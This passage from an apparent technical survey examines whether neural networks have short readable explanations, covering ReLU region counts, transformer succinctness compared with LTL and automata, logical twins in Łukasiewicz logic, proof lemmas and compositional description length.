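The fourth premise of the argument for blow-up was that the networks people care about compute functions with no short readable description. Region counts can test the narrower claim that training produces networks in which depth multiplies the cases, as it does in the tent map.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, found that it usually doesn't, at least in small networks. They counted activation regions, which are sets of inputs with the same pattern of units on and off. There are always at least as many of these as linear regions, and usually about as many. For a network with random weights and biases, N units and d ≤ N inputs, they proved that the average number of activation regions per unit of volume, in a large enough cube, is at most

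(T·N)^d / d!.

The constant T depends on how steeply the units' totals change and how tightly their biases cluster. The number of layers does not appear in the formula, but it can affect T.

Along a line, a new region begins wherever a unit switches on or off, so a unit can switch many times only if its total repeatedly crosses its threshold. This happens in the repeated tent map because each layer's output sweeps the full range from 0 to 1 and the next threshold is in the middle of that range. Random weights rarely line up this way, and Hanin and Rolnick think such alignment is also hard to learn through training. The number of regions along a line therefore tends to be roughly proportional to N, whatever the depth.

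They checked this during training on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. For networks of several shapes, they counted the regions in planes through the origin and two random training images, averaging over ten training runs and five planes per run. The counts started near N²/2, which is 1,800 for three layers of 20 units. The counts fell slightly and then recovered over 20 passes through the data, and never grew exponentially.

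Recognising digits may be too easy to need many regions, so Hanin and Rolnick also gave networks with three layers of 32 units tasks that should benefit from more. In one, they replaced some of the MNIST labels with random ones, which the network had to memorise. Along lines through the images, the number of regions stayed near the predicted 96, rising slightly when there was more to memorise, while the maximum for this architecture is 33³ = 35,937. In another, the network had to memorise random labels for random points in a plane. It started with about 4,608 regions and ended with at most a small multiple of that, although some choices of weights would give at least 35 million. Changing the learning rate or the scale of the initial weights made little difference. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) adds that some of Hanin and Rolnick's experiments suggest that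 shallow networks have slightly more regions than deep ones.

However, these counts are for lines and planes, while the space of MNIST images has 784 dimensions. When a network has fewer units than inputs, Hanin and Rolnick's bound becomes 2^N for N units, or about 8 × 10²⁸ for 96 units. So even for a tiny network, the theorem does not rule out an astronomical number of regions in the whole space of images. The theorem also assumes that no units share weights, which excludes recurrent networks because they apply the same module repeatedly, as the tent-map network can.

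Regions can be counted exactly over more than a line or plane only in small cases. Serra and colleagues made the first such counts, for MNIST networks with 22 hidden units in two layers. More recently, Qi and colleagues enumerated every region within a bounded part of the input space for small trained networks with two or more inputs. When they made the training task harder by adding more randomly labelled points, the trained networks had markedly fewer regions.

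Hanin and Rolnick found slightly more regions when there was more to memorise, which seems to contradict this. But the trend broke down in their experiments too, at the hardest setting, where the network essentially failed to learn. Qi and colleagues also report that the sharpest drops often came with poor boundaries between the classes. A low region count may therefore mean that a network has learned either a simple rule or very little.

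All of these experiments used small, fully connected ReLU networks. A standard transformer has no linear regions in this sense, because its attention layers multiply values together and normalise them. The counts therefore don't directly apply to language models.

### Regions and the length of an explanation

Researchers still use the number and structure of regions to measure a network's complexity, for example in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026). The number of regions is a reliable measure of how long an explanation must be only for formats that state a linear formula for each case. A list of linear cases needs at least one entry per region, and a tree with linear formulas at its leaves needs at least one leaf per region. Explanations in other formats can be far shorter or far longer than the count suggests.

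Consider a network that adds up the positive numbers among its n inputs:

ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + … + ReLU(xₙ).

A network with one hidden layer can add up the positive numbers among its n inputs. Each combination of input signs has a different linear formula, so the network has 2ⁿ regions, more than 10¹⁵ for 50 inputs. Yet "add up the positive inputs" explains it completely. The example also shows that a network with many inputs can have a huge number of regions without being deep. Serra and colleagues prove that if a network has at least as many inputs as units, putting all the units in one layer allows more regions than spreading them evenly over several.

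A linear function of a million inputs has only one region, but if its weights follow no pattern, an exact description has to list all million of them.

A large number of regions also doesn't by itself mean that an explanation must be long. If a network has exponentially more regions than weights, the regions' formulas can't all be independent, because the same few weights determine every one of them. Montúfar and colleagues similarly note that functions produced by folding look complicated but have a rigid structure because of the repetition. The list of regions is long because it writes out the same computation repeatedly, which a format that can describe the computation once and reuse it doesn't have to do.

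So the low region counts in trained networks do not refute the fourth premise, and counts near the maximum would not have established it. The low counts do undermine one common argument for it, that trained deep networks must have exponentially more cases than shallow ones because some deep networks do.

The low counts also have a practical use. Suppose someone wants to know how a network's output changes as one input rises and the rest stay fixed, such as how a credit score depends on income. For a network of 96 ReLU units like the ones Hanin and Rolnick trained, an exact answer would probably take around a hundred linear pieces, few enough to plot on one page, though the architecture allows 35,937.

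## Transformers compared with temporal logic, recurrent networks and automata

A standard transformer has no linear regions to count, so theorists compare transformers with other formats by the languages they define. They treat a transformer as a test that accepts or rejects strings of symbols, called words. The words it accepts form its language, which a formula, a program or an automaton can also describe. The exponential gap that Bergsträßer and colleagues found between transformers and LTL concerns such languages. Their proof shows which kind of computation LTL can't express briefly, which helps in judging whether other formats have the same problem.

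### Three ways to describe a language

A hard-attention transformer first replaces each symbol with a list of numbers, called a vector. At each position, an attention layer scores the other positions by multiplying numbers from the current vector with numbers from theirs. It picks the position with the highest score and combines that position's vector with the current one. If several positions tie, a fixed rule picks the leftmost or the rightmost. A mask can limit the choice to earlier or later positions. Other layers apply ReLU at each position separately, and the final answer depends only on the vector at the last position.

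Suppose an attention layer gives all earlier positions the same score and breaks ties by choosing the rightmost one. Each position then copies from the one just before it. The last position can therefore test whether a word ends in "ab" by checking that its own symbol is b and the copied symbol is a.

An LTL formula is true or false at each position of a word. Its basic statements name the symbol at that position, and it can combine statements with "and", "or" and "not". It can also use "φ since ψ", which means that ψ was true at some earlier position and φ has been true at every position in between. The operator "until" does the same for later positions. For example, the formula

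\# and (b since #)

is true at the end of a#bbb#, because only b's separate the last # from an earlier one. It is false at the end of a#bab#.

B-RASP is a small programming language that Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, introduced as a link between the other two. A program is a list of lines, and each line computes a yes-or-no value at every position. Some lines just combine the values of earlier lines at the same position. The others are attention lines, such as:

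*Among the positions j before i, find the last one where S(i, j) is true and return V(i, j). If there is none, return D(i).*

Here i is the current position, and S, V and D are conditions built from earlier lines. An attention line can also search later positions or take the first match instead of the last.

In one example, a recall task, the input alternates letters and digits, as in a3b2b1a2, and the program must replace each digit with the one that followed the same letter last time. The final 2 follows an a, so its answer is 3. For each letter, one line of the program records whether the previous symbol was that letter. An attention line then finds the most recent earlier digit that followed the same letter as the current digit.

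Yang and colleagues prove that hard-attention transformers, LTL and B-RASP describe exactly the same languages, provided that masks are the transformer's only source of information about order. The three formats can therefore differ only in size. None of the three can describe parity. A finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads one symbol at a time, can do so with just two states, "even" and "odd".

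The recall task suggests where LTL might have trouble. With "since", a formula can describe the last earlier position that has some fixed property, such as following an a. It cannot directly describe the last earlier position that matches the current one, so it needs a separate case for each letter. Three letters need only three cases, but 20-bit keys would need about a million. The translation from B-RASP to LTL by Yang and colleagues grows exponentially for this reason. Ruling out a shorter translation takes a separate proof.

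### Checking a counter with one attention step

The proof by Bergsträßer and colleagues starts with a short program whose accepted words are all very long. In their four-bit example, a word must count from 0000 to 1111, with a letter after each number:

0000a#0001b#0010c#0011b# … 1111b#

Neighbouring letters must also form one of the pairs ab, ba, bc or cb.

At each #, four lines collect the four bits to its left. One attention line then picks the previous # and compares its number with the current one. The current number is one larger than the previous one if, for some k, the last k − 1 bits change from 1 to 0, the next bit to the left changes from 0 to 1, and the rest stay the same. For example, k is 2 when 0101 changes to 0110. The attention line lists the four possible values of k. A similar line checks the letters, and a few more check that the count starts at 0000, ends at 1111 and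 has no errors.

With four bits, the accepted words have 16 blocks of six symbols, or 96 symbols in total. With N bits, they have 2^N blocks of N + 2 symbols, which is about 23 million symbols when N is 20. The size of the comparison is proportional to N², because it needs N cases that each involve N bits.

This doesn't yet separate transformers from LTL. The blocks all have the same length, so a polynomial-size LTL formula can compare each bit with the one N + 2 positions earlier.

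### Stacking the rows

The next step is to put many such counts one after another and treat them as the rows of a wall of square tiles. The wall has 2^N columns and any number of rows, and each tile has a number on each of its four edges. Touching edges must have equal numbers, edges on the outside of the wall must be 0, and the tile in the top right corner must be of a given type. The tiling problem is to decide whether a given set of tile types can fill such a wall.

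A word can describe a wall row by row from the bottom, giving the column number, the tile type and a # for each tile. To check the left and right edges, a program compares each tile with the previous one, as before. To check the upper and lower edges, it compares each tile with the one below, which came 2^N tiles earlier. A single attention line can find that tile by looking for the last earlier # with the same column number. With 20-bit column numbers, the match is about 23 million symbols back. The size of the whole program is polynomial in N and the number of tile types.

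Walls of this kind can imitate a Turing machine, a simple formal model of a computer. Each row records the machine's complete memory, and the edge rules allow only a legal next step in the row above. Bergsträßer and colleagues choose a machine that counts in binary from zero up to the largest number with 2^n bits. This takes at least 2^(2^n) steps, so the wall must have at least that many rows. For n = 2, the machine counts from 0000 to 1111, which takes at least 16 rows. For n = 5 it takes more than 4 billion rows, and for n = 10 more than 10³⁰⁸.

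The machine is simple enough to need only polynomially many tile types, so the program that checks the wall also has size polynomial in n. Yet the shortest word the program accepts has at least 2^(2^n) symbols.

The last step converts the program into a transformer. The critical part is the search for a matching column number. The transformer scores each earlier # by how many of its bits agree with the current column number, which it computes by multiplying the bits in pairs and adding the products. If the current column is 0110, another 0110 scores 4 and 0111 scores 3. Ties go to the rightmost #, so the transformer selects the most recent match, which is the tile below. The bottom row has no match, so the next layers check whether all the bits agree and use the default answer if they don't. The resulting transformer is only polynomially larger than the program.

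### From long words to large descriptions

All the lower bounds follow from the length of the shortest accepted word. If an automaton accepts any word, it accepts one with fewer symbols than it has states. A longer word would return it to an earlier state, and removing the symbols between the two visits would leave a shorter accepted word. An automaton for the nth language therefore needs more than 2^(2^n) states, which is doubly exponential in n.

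An LTL formula of size s has an equivalent automaton with at most 2^(cs) states, for some constant c. For the nth language, cs must therefore be at least 2^n, so the size of the formula grows at least exponentially with n.

A recurrent neural network (RNN) also reads one symbol at a time, and it stores everything it remembers in a fixed number of values. With D values of k bits each, it can be in at most 2^(kD) states, so it needs more than 2^n bits of memory. The same holds for state-space models, a newer kind of network with fixed-size memory. A transformer needs less memory because it can go back to the input.

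| Format | Size for the nth language | n = 10 | n = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-attention transformer, B-RASP | polynomial in n | not calculated | not calculated |
| LTL formula | at least 2^n / c | 1,024 / c | about 1 billion / c |
| Recurrent network | more than 2^n bits of memory | 1,024 bits | about 1 billion bits |
| Finite automaton | more than 2^(2^n) states | about 10³⁰⁸ | a number with 323 million digits |

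The lower bound for recurrent networks is only 1,024 bits at n = 10, which fit into 32 ordinary 32-bit numbers. At n = 30 it is about 134 megabytes. Bergsträßer and colleagues don't calculate the polynomial for the transformer, so we can't tell from the theorem how large a transformer has to be before it is smaller than the alternatives.

They also prove that the gap to LTL is at most exponential, whereas earlier translations were doubly exponential. Every number inside a hard-attention transformer needs only polynomially many bits, so at most exponentially many different vectors can occur. For each layer and each possible vector, one can write a formula that is true exactly where the layer outputs that vector. The formulas do no arithmetic, because one can work out in advance which vectors lead to which. They need "since" and "until" only to describe which position attention selects. Converting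 the formula into an automaton adds another exponential, so the gap to automata is at most doubly exponential.

In the other direction, every LTL formula has an equivalent transformer that is at most polynomially larger. An attention layer can evaluate "φ since ψ" by finding the last earlier position where φ was false or ψ was true, and checking whether ψ was true there. Transformers of this kind are therefore strictly more succinct than LTL, in the sense defined earlier for circuits and formulas. The best known translation from automata to transformers can produce a transformer exponentially larger than the automaton, even for languages that both can describe.

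### Checking a transformer

A transformer this compact is hard to check. The emptiness problem asks whether a transformer accepts at least one input. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) point out in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* that many practical questions take this form. For example, to verify that a transformer accepts only inputs where every key has a proper value after it, we can look for an accepted input that breaks the rule. To confirm that a spam filter always rejects messages containing certain words, we can look for an accepted message that contains them all.

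As noted earlier, emptiness is EXPSPACE-complete for hard-attention transformers, so it is among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove this with the same walls of tiles. The tiling problem is known to be this hard, and the transformer for a set of tile types accepts at least one word exactly when those tiles can fill a wall. A fast test for emptiness would therefore also solve the tiling problem quickly. Exponential memory is also enough, because one can translate the transformer into an exponentially long LTL formula and test that formula with memory polynomial in its length.

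Deciding whether two transformers are equivalent is just as hard, since emptiness is the special case where one of them rejects everything. For deterministic finite automata, both problems take polynomial time. This is the same trade-off as in the knowledge compilation map, where fewer kinds of query can be answered quickly in the more compact formats.

Emptiness drops to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, if every attention layer looks only at earlier positions and breaks ties to the left. Such a layer finds the first match instead of the latest one, so it can't always reach the tile below.

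Sälzer and colleagues had already shown that emptiness is NEXP-hard for transformers whose numbers have a fixed number of bits, and undecidable for a more idealised kind. Their method implies that transformers can be exponentially smaller than automata, but it doesn't yield a comparison with LTL or recurrent networks. They also studied inputs of at most L symbols, as in any real system with a limited context window. The problem is then always decidable, and for their idealised transformers it is NP-complete when L itself counts as the size of the problem, which is still hard but much less so.

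### Could anyone meet the hard transformers in practice?

The paper by Bergsträßer and colleagues won one of two Outstanding Paper awards at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. In *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) wrote that the award committee found the paper's conceptual message intriguing "notwithstanding critiques". They did not list the critiques, but the proof has some clear limits as evidence about explanations.

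One is that the words are very long. For n = 5, the shortest accepted word has more than 4 billion symbols, so a transformer from this family with a context window of a million symbols would answer no to every input it could read. "It always answers no" would be a complete and exact explanation of its behaviour on those inputs. Training on examples would also not favour such a transformer, because every word of practical length is a negative example and a network that always answers no would fit the data equally well.

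A simpler language has the same exponential gap with much shorter words, so word length is not a good reason to dismiss the gap. Each block of a word contains an N-bit key, a value of 0 or 1, and a #, and the word is in the language if no key appears with two different values. A short B-RASP program can check this with the attention step used earlier to find the tile below. It finds the last block with the same key and compares the values.

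Some accepted words go through all 2^N keys with their values and then repeat the whole list. If an automaton were in the same state halfway through two such words with different lists, it would wrongly accept the first half of one followed by the second half of the other, in which some key changes its value. The automaton therefore needs a different state for each of the 2^(2^N) possible lists. By the same steps as before, a recurrent network needs at least 2^N bits of memory, and the size of an LTL formula must be at least proportional to 2^N. With 10-bit keys, the words in this argument have only 24,576 symbols.

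This operation is also much more realistic than a giant counter. Researchers study recall tasks of this kind in connection with induction heads, attention heads in trained transformers that find an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and copy what came after it. But Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open whether training finds transformers that are exponentially more succinct than LTL, and they describe the empirical evidence on learning succinct transformers as mixed.

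### A short program where LTL fails

The proof depends on writing the hard transformers as short programs, which also weakens the argument for blow-up. The program for the tiling problem has five parts: the word has the right shape, the column numbers count up correctly, the last tile is the right one, the outside edges are 0, and touching edges match. A person who knows what the tiles are for can follow each part. The key-value language has an even shorter explanation, namely that a key always keeps its value. LTL can't express this briefly because it can't write "the same key as here" without listing the keys.

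The second premise of the argument is that readable formats can't express some networks compactly. The theorem therefore supports this premise for LTL, but not for readable formats in general. If an engineer insisted on LTL, perhaps because existing verification tools accept it, some networks would require exponentially long formulas.

Every hard-attention transformer has an equivalent B-RASP program that is at most polynomially larger. Bergsträßer and colleagues don't state this, but it follows from their result that polynomially many bits are enough for each number. A program can use a separate line for each bit and do the transformer's arithmetic as a computer chip would. To find the highest attention score, it can determine the score's bits one by one, starting with the most significant, and then find a position with that score.

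A faithful explanation of this type of transformer never has to be exponentially long. But a program that imitates the arithmetic bit by bit would normally help a reader no more than the list of weights. The five-part program is readable because its designers started from a purpose and gave each line a meaning. No theorem guarantees that a trained transformer has a program like that.

### Ordinary attention

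Real transformers use softmax attention, which takes a weighted average over all available positions instead of copying from one. Yang and colleagues (2023) give some reasons to study hard attention anyway. For example, trained transformers often concentrate their attention on very few positions, and they fail to learn parity in practice, although softmax attention can compute it in theory. Yang and colleagues state that their results don't apply to softmax transformers.

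*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) studies softmax transformers that round every number, including those inside the attention layers, to a fixed number of bits. These transformers recognise the same languages as a restricted temporal logic whose main operator is "at some earlier position". If such a transformer accepts any word, it accepts one of at most exponential length. The counting construction above needs doubly exponential length, so these transformers can't implement it.

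Transformers can also be exponentially smaller than equivalent formulas in the restricted logic. A single layer with p bits of precision can test whether a word contains at least 2^p a's. A formula can only count them by nesting ("there was an a, and before that an a, and so on"), so it needs 2^p levels. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word made up of exactly 1,000 a's. A formula for it needs 1,000 levels of nesting, which would suggest a transformer with 1,000 layers, but in experiments one layer is enough.

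Here too, the problem disappears in another format, C-RASP₊, which can count directly with statements such as "the number of a's so far is at least 1,000". It describes the same languages as the restricted logic, but the size of a counting statement depends only on how many digits the number has. Yang and colleagues show that every softmax transformer of this kind has an equivalent formula in the restricted logic that is at most exponentially large. Their translation into C-RASP₊ can also be exponentially long, and they leave open whether a polynomial one always exists. A proof that one doesn't always exist would be stronger evidence for blow-up than the results on LTL, because it would apply to a format that can both count and reuse earlier lines.

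Yang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether a transformer without rounding in its attention layers accepts at least one word, even if the transformer has only two layers. With rounding, one can check this by searching through all words up to the exponential bound.

Some evidence also suggests that transformers learn best when a short program exists. Zetzsche and colleagues compare two tasks with a limit k: deciding whether a word has more than k a's, and deciding whether it has an even number of a's that is at most k. The size of their C-RASP₊ program grows only with the number of digits in k for the first task, but polynomially with k itself for the second. Their upper bound on the number of training examples is correspondingly polynomial in k for the first task and exponential for the second. In experiments, transformers trained on short words did much better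 on longer words in the first task than in the second, where they failed to generalize even with k = 50.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, looked for such programs inside small trained transformers. They replaced the normalisation steps with linear ones and translated the transformer into a related programming language. The full translation is exponentially large because it has a separate variable for every path through the layers. They then removed whatever had little effect on the output, and accepted a program if its predictions matched the transformer's on at least 90% of inputs. For transformers that work on longer inputs than they were trained on, a short, readable program often remains. For the others, the method fails, either because no short program exists or because the search can't find one.

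## Formats that stay short by naming and reusing parts

The full translation by Huang and colleagues, like several of the huge texts in earlier sections, is long because it repeats the same steps in full every time they are needed.

Programmers and mathematicians avoid repeating an intermediate result by naming it once and then using the name. Each step then adds one line, however many later steps refer to it.

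Nobody has proved that naming and reusing parts can shorten ordinary logical formulas by more than a polynomial amount. This is the open question of whether circuits can be that much smaller than equivalent formulas. For formulas whose values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, a proof of a few lines shows that naming parts can shorten them by more than a polynomial amount.

### The tent map as a formula

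In Łukasiewicz logic, a statement can have any truth value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Its operations are

¬x = 1 − x,
x ⊕ y = min(1, x + y),
x ⊙ y = max(0, x + y − 1).

If the values are only 0 and 1, these are the usual "not", "or" and "and". Zhang and Bölcskei (2024), in *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks*, show that formulas in this logic express exactly the functions computed by ReLU networks with whole-number weights, if inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1. The tent map, for example, is

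T(x) = (x ⊕ x) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ x).

For x = 0.3, the left part is 0.6 and the right part is 1, so the result is 0.6.

To apply T repeatedly, their method replaces every x with the whole formula. Since x appears four times, s applications produce a formula with 4^s mentions of x, which is about 1.1 trillion for s = 20. With names, 20 lines are enough:

y₁ = (x ⊕ x) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ x)
y₂ = (y₁ ⊕ y₁) ⊙ ¬(y₁ ⊙ y₁)

and so on up to y₂₀, with 80 mentions in total.

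A cleverer formula without names could be shorter than 4^s, but it would still be exponentially long. Each occurrence of x can add at most 1 to the steepness of the formula's graph, because ⊕ and ⊙ at most add the slopes of their two parts and ¬ only reverses the sign of a slope. Applying the tent map 20 times gives a graph with steepness 2²⁰, so x must appear at least 1,048,576 times in any formula for it without names.

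The length of an extracted formula also depends on the network it comes from. If Zhang and Bölcskei start from a network that computes the same function with a single hidden layer, the length grows roughly as 2^(2^(s+1)). In another test, they generated random formulas with 4 to 14 mentions of x, turned them into deep networks, and extracted formulas from those networks. The extracted formulas were almost as short as the originals. But they built these networks from short formulas, so the test doesn't show that trained networks contain this kind of structure.

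### A logical twin

Preto and Finger (2026), in *A Polynomial-Size Logical Twin for Neural Networks*, use names to translate any ReLU network with fractional weights into a set of formulas in Łukasiewicz logic, which they call a logical twin. The network's inputs must lie between 0 and 1, and its last layer must clip outputs to the same range. Preto and Finger compare their construction with two earlier approaches, both of which can produce exponentially long texts.

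One of these methods goes through every combination of unit modes and works out the region and linear formula for each. A network with five hidden layers of seven units and one output has 2³⁵ × 3, or about 100 billion, combinations. The factor of 3 covers an output that is stuck at 0, stuck at 1, or in between. Most combinations never occur, so three of the random networks tested at this size had only 638, 156 and 50 regions. Skipping some of the impossible combinations helps, but the work still grew exponentially in the researchers' earlier experiments.

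The other approach adds names to Zhang and Bölcskei's method. This removes the repeated copying, but large outputs can still make the explanation long. Truth values stop at 1, while the output of a ReLU unit can be much larger, so the method splits a unit whose output can reach M into ⌊M⌋ + 1 units that each cover a range of 1. For example, 2.4 becomes 1 + 1 + 0.4. If each of six layers multiplies its input by ten, the last output can reach a million, and the method replaces one unit with more than a million. Names can't prevent this, because the extra units are all different.

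Preto and Finger avoid it by rescaling. They divide each unit's output by its largest possible value and multiply the weights that read it by the same number. One of their examples has two inputs and two hidden units:

a = ReLU(4/3·x₁ − x₂)
b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1/2)
output = a + b + 1/2, cut off at 0 and 1.

Here a can reach 4/3 and b can reach 3/2. The rescaled network is

a′ = x₁ − 3/4·x₂
b′ = 2/3·x₁ − 2/3·x₂ + 1/3
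output = 4/3·a′ + 3/2·b′ + 1/2,

with all three values cut off at 0 and 1. If x₁ is 1/8 and x₂ is 1/2, the hidden values change from 0 and 1/8 to 0 and 1/12, while the output remains 5/8. The number of units also stays the same.

The next obstacle is that formulas in this logic can only express whole-number weights. Names solve this too. The twin includes conditions that must be fully true, and a condition of the form "A ↔ B" is fully true exactly when A and B have the same value. The condition

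Z ↔ ¬(Z ⊕ Z)

therefore forces Z to equal 1 − 2Z, which makes it 1/3. No formula without names could express that constant. Names also shorten large weights. Instead of adding a million copies of a value, one can double it 19 times, naming each result, and then add seven of the named values.

Finally, each unit's output gets a name. One condition sets the name equal to the unit's formula, and another passes its value on to the next layer. The formula appears only once, even if 50 units use its result. Preto and Finger prove that the twin's length and the time needed to write it are polynomial in the network's size in bits. The twin gives the right output for every input. Each named value equals the corresponding unit's output divided by a known constant, so the twin is also mechanistically faithful apart from this rescaling.

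They tested the three methods on random networks with five hidden layers of one to seven units, using 100 networks of each width. Going through the regions was the slowest method. Splitting the units was much faster but produced longer texts. The new method was faster than splitting and produced shorter texts. They then applied the new method to larger random networks, where it took less than 5 seconds on average for ten layers of 50 units.

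None of these networks had been trained. In the comparisons, the weights were random numbers between −1 and 2, so a layer of seven units typically makes the largest possible value about five times larger. This growth is bad for the splitting method, which might do better on networks with smaller weights. The software also rounds weights to fractions with limited numerators and denominators, so the twins in the experiments could be slightly inexact, even though the theorem guarantees an exact one.

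### Proofs with and without lemmas

Logicians have studied the value of names for much longer through lemmas, which are intermediate claims that one proves once and then uses. In the 1930s, Gerhard Gentzen proved that any proof in standard first-order logic that uses lemmas can be rewritten without them. The rewritten proof can be far longer.

Suppose that 0 has some property P, and that whenever a number x has it, so does x + 1. Proving that 2²⁰ has P by going up one number at a time takes 1,048,576 steps. It's much quicker to prove a series of lemmas. Using the rule twice shows that P passes from any x to x + 2. Using this lemma twice shows that it passes from any x to x + 4, and so on. After 20 lemmas, one more step gets from 0 to 2²⁰, for a total of 41 steps.

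Lemmas about more complicated statements can shorten proofs much more. Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov showed around 1980 that removing lemmas can lengthen a proof beyond any fixed tower of exponentials. A tower of four 2s, 2^(2^(2^2)), is 65,536, and a tower of five 2s has 19,729 digits. Buss (2012) proved in *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination* that the tower's height can be as large as the nesting depth of the original proof's formulas, minus a constant.

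In *Don't eliminate cut* (1984), the philosopher George Boolos gave an example of how much lemmas can shorten a proof ("cut" is the technical name for using a lemma). The proof takes a few pages with lemmas, but without them it would not fit in the physical universe, according to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026). Boolos concluded that "sustained ordinary reasoning cannot be carried on" in systems that lack lemmas (quoted in *Explosion and Cut Required*).

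The lemmas about P differ in an important way from the names in a logical twin. A name in the twin refers to one value, such as the output of a particular unit. Each lemma applies to every x, so one can use it at many different places. Definitions can be general in this way too. Starting from the tent map T, define

T₁(x) = T(T(x)), T₂(x) = T₁(T₁(x)),

and so on up to T₂₀. These 20 short definitions describe a network that applies T about a million times, using over two million units. A logical twin of that network would need a name for every unit. Naming values can bring an explanation down to roughly the size of the network, while naming procedures can make it much smaller if the network repeats itself.

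Aryal measured how much lemmas save in real proofs, using mathlib, the main library for the proof-checking program Lean. Some of its proofs would be 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁴⁵⁰ times longer without their intermediate claims. But 74% of the intermediate claims in mathlib are used only once. A claim that is used u times and has a proof of size p saves space only if

(u − 1)·p > u + 1.

A claim used twice saves space if its proof has more than three steps, but a claim used once never saves space. Most of these claims therefore make a proof slightly longer, though they can make it easier to follow.

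Aryal also examined 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written proofs. These projects achieved 31% of the shortening available from reusing repeated pieces, compared with 73% in mathlib. Intermediate claims made 40% of the proofs longer, compared with 13% in mathlib. Editing may explain part of the difference, since reviewers shorten and rewrite mathlib proofs before accepting them. Still, the results suggest that a system can write correct proofs without choosing its lemmas well. AI-written explanations of networks could have the same problem.

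Naming and reusing parts isn't enough to keep every format short, since length also depends on the basic steps a format allows. The exponential lower bound for LTL holds even if a formula can name and reuse its parts, because the equivalent automaton only has to keep track of the distinct parts. LTL lacks the matching step, and names can't supply it. The available steps also affect the length of proofs. *Proof Theory of Quantifier Shifts* (2026) includes Aguilera and Baaz's theorem that adding rules for moving "for all" and "there exists" within a formula can shorten proofs by more than any fixed tower of exponentials, even when no proof uses lemmas.

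### Is this just the network in other notation?

One objection to the logical twin is that it's only the network in other notation, since it names every unit and its formulas contain the same weights, rescaled. *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen, 2026) gives this view some support by proving that ReLU networks with fractional weights have the same expressive power, up to scaling, as Łukasiewicz logic with a constant for every fraction between 0 and 1. The constants play much the same role as the network's weights and biases. If the two formats correspond this closely, a reader may learn little from translating one into the other.

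Preto and Finger partly concede this, writing that people can't necessarily interpret logical formulas, especially large ones. They see formal verification as a more immediate use for the twins. For example, a verification tool might check whether small changes to an input can change the network's answer. They also suggest that lists of regions, because they are organised differently from the network, could support other kinds of interpretation, even though they are usually longer and harder to compute.

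The objection seems right about readability. The largest networks in their experiments had about 25,000 weights, and nobody would understand such a network by reading its twin. A reader can tell what the running answer in the parity procedure means, but can look up only how to calculate H₁₇.

But the objection isn't enough to defend the second premise of the argument for blow-up, that readable formats can't express some networks compactly. If Łukasiewicz logic with names is a readable format, the twin is a counterexample for every network it covers. If it isn't readable, the reason can't be that its texts are exponentially long or that its individual steps are too hard. Defending the premise would then require another account of what makes a text readable, which theorems about length don't provide.

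The same problem arises well beyond ReLU networks. Gauderis and colleagues cite a result that every efficiently computable function can be built from polynomially many smaller functions, each with only a few inputs. Any such function therefore has an exact explanation of polynomial length that is readable in the weak sense. A defender of the second premise has to require more of a readable explanation, for instance that its named parts correspond to concepts the reader already has.

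### The cost of the wiring and the parts

Gauderis and colleagues propose a measure that can help distinguish a useful restructuring from a mere change of notation. They call it compositional description length, and it is the sum of three costs:

wiring + parts + interpretation.

The wiring describes how the parts connect. The explanation describes each distinct part once, even if the network uses it many times. The interpretation cost is the effort of relating the parts to human concepts, which depends on the reader.

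A small linear classifier illustrates the first two measures. It has 64 input features and produces four scores, two for the animal in a picture and two for its colour. Each weight counts as 8 bits, and each part or connection in the diagram counts as 16.

| Arrangement | Weights | Parts and connections | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part computes everything | 256 | 3 | 2,096 |
| Separate animal and colour parts, both reading four shared values | 208 | 10 | 1,824 |
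| The colour part no longer reads the shared values | 200 | 9 | 1,744 |

The last step is allowed only if it leaves the classifier's function unchanged. It saves just 80 bits, but it's probably the most useful step for a reader, who can now study how the classifier recognises colour without looking at the part that recognises animals.

Splitting a part doesn't always lower the total. Suppose a part has four inputs, four outputs and 16 weights. Routing it through two intermediate values still takes 16 weights, and the extra part and connection add 32 bits. With 64 inputs and 64 outputs, routing through four intermediate values would reduce the number of weights from 4,096 to 512, if the function can be computed that way.

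Reuse also lowers the total. Twenty tent maps in a row take 1,616 bits by this count if each has its own description, but 704 bits if they share one. The logical twin doesn't get shorter this way, because it keeps all of the network's units and connections and adds more names. By this measure, the shared description is a real improvement, while the twin is little more than the network in other notation.

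The difficulty of interpretation is harder to account for. Gauderis and colleagues point out that restructuring a network can shorten its description but make its parts harder to understand. The new version is better overall only if it saves at least as much on wiring and parts as it adds in interpretation. They prove that this always holds if the coding scheme gives shorter descriptions to networks that are easier to interpret. But finding such a scheme requires knowing what people find easy to interpret, which the example doesn't measure.

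### The argument from expert systems

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that no complete explanation of a large language model (LLM) can exist, whatever its length. The argument relies on the history of expert systems, programs popular in the 1980s. Engineers built them by interviewing specialists and writing down the specialists' knowledge as if-then rules.

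1. Suppose that an LLM can be fully explained.
2. Then some set of human-readable rules describes its behaviour on all inputs.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than LLMs.
5. So the rules can't describe everything the LLM does, which is a contradiction.

Cheng concludes that the valuable capabilities of LLMs are exactly those that rules can't capture, since expert systems already had the rest.

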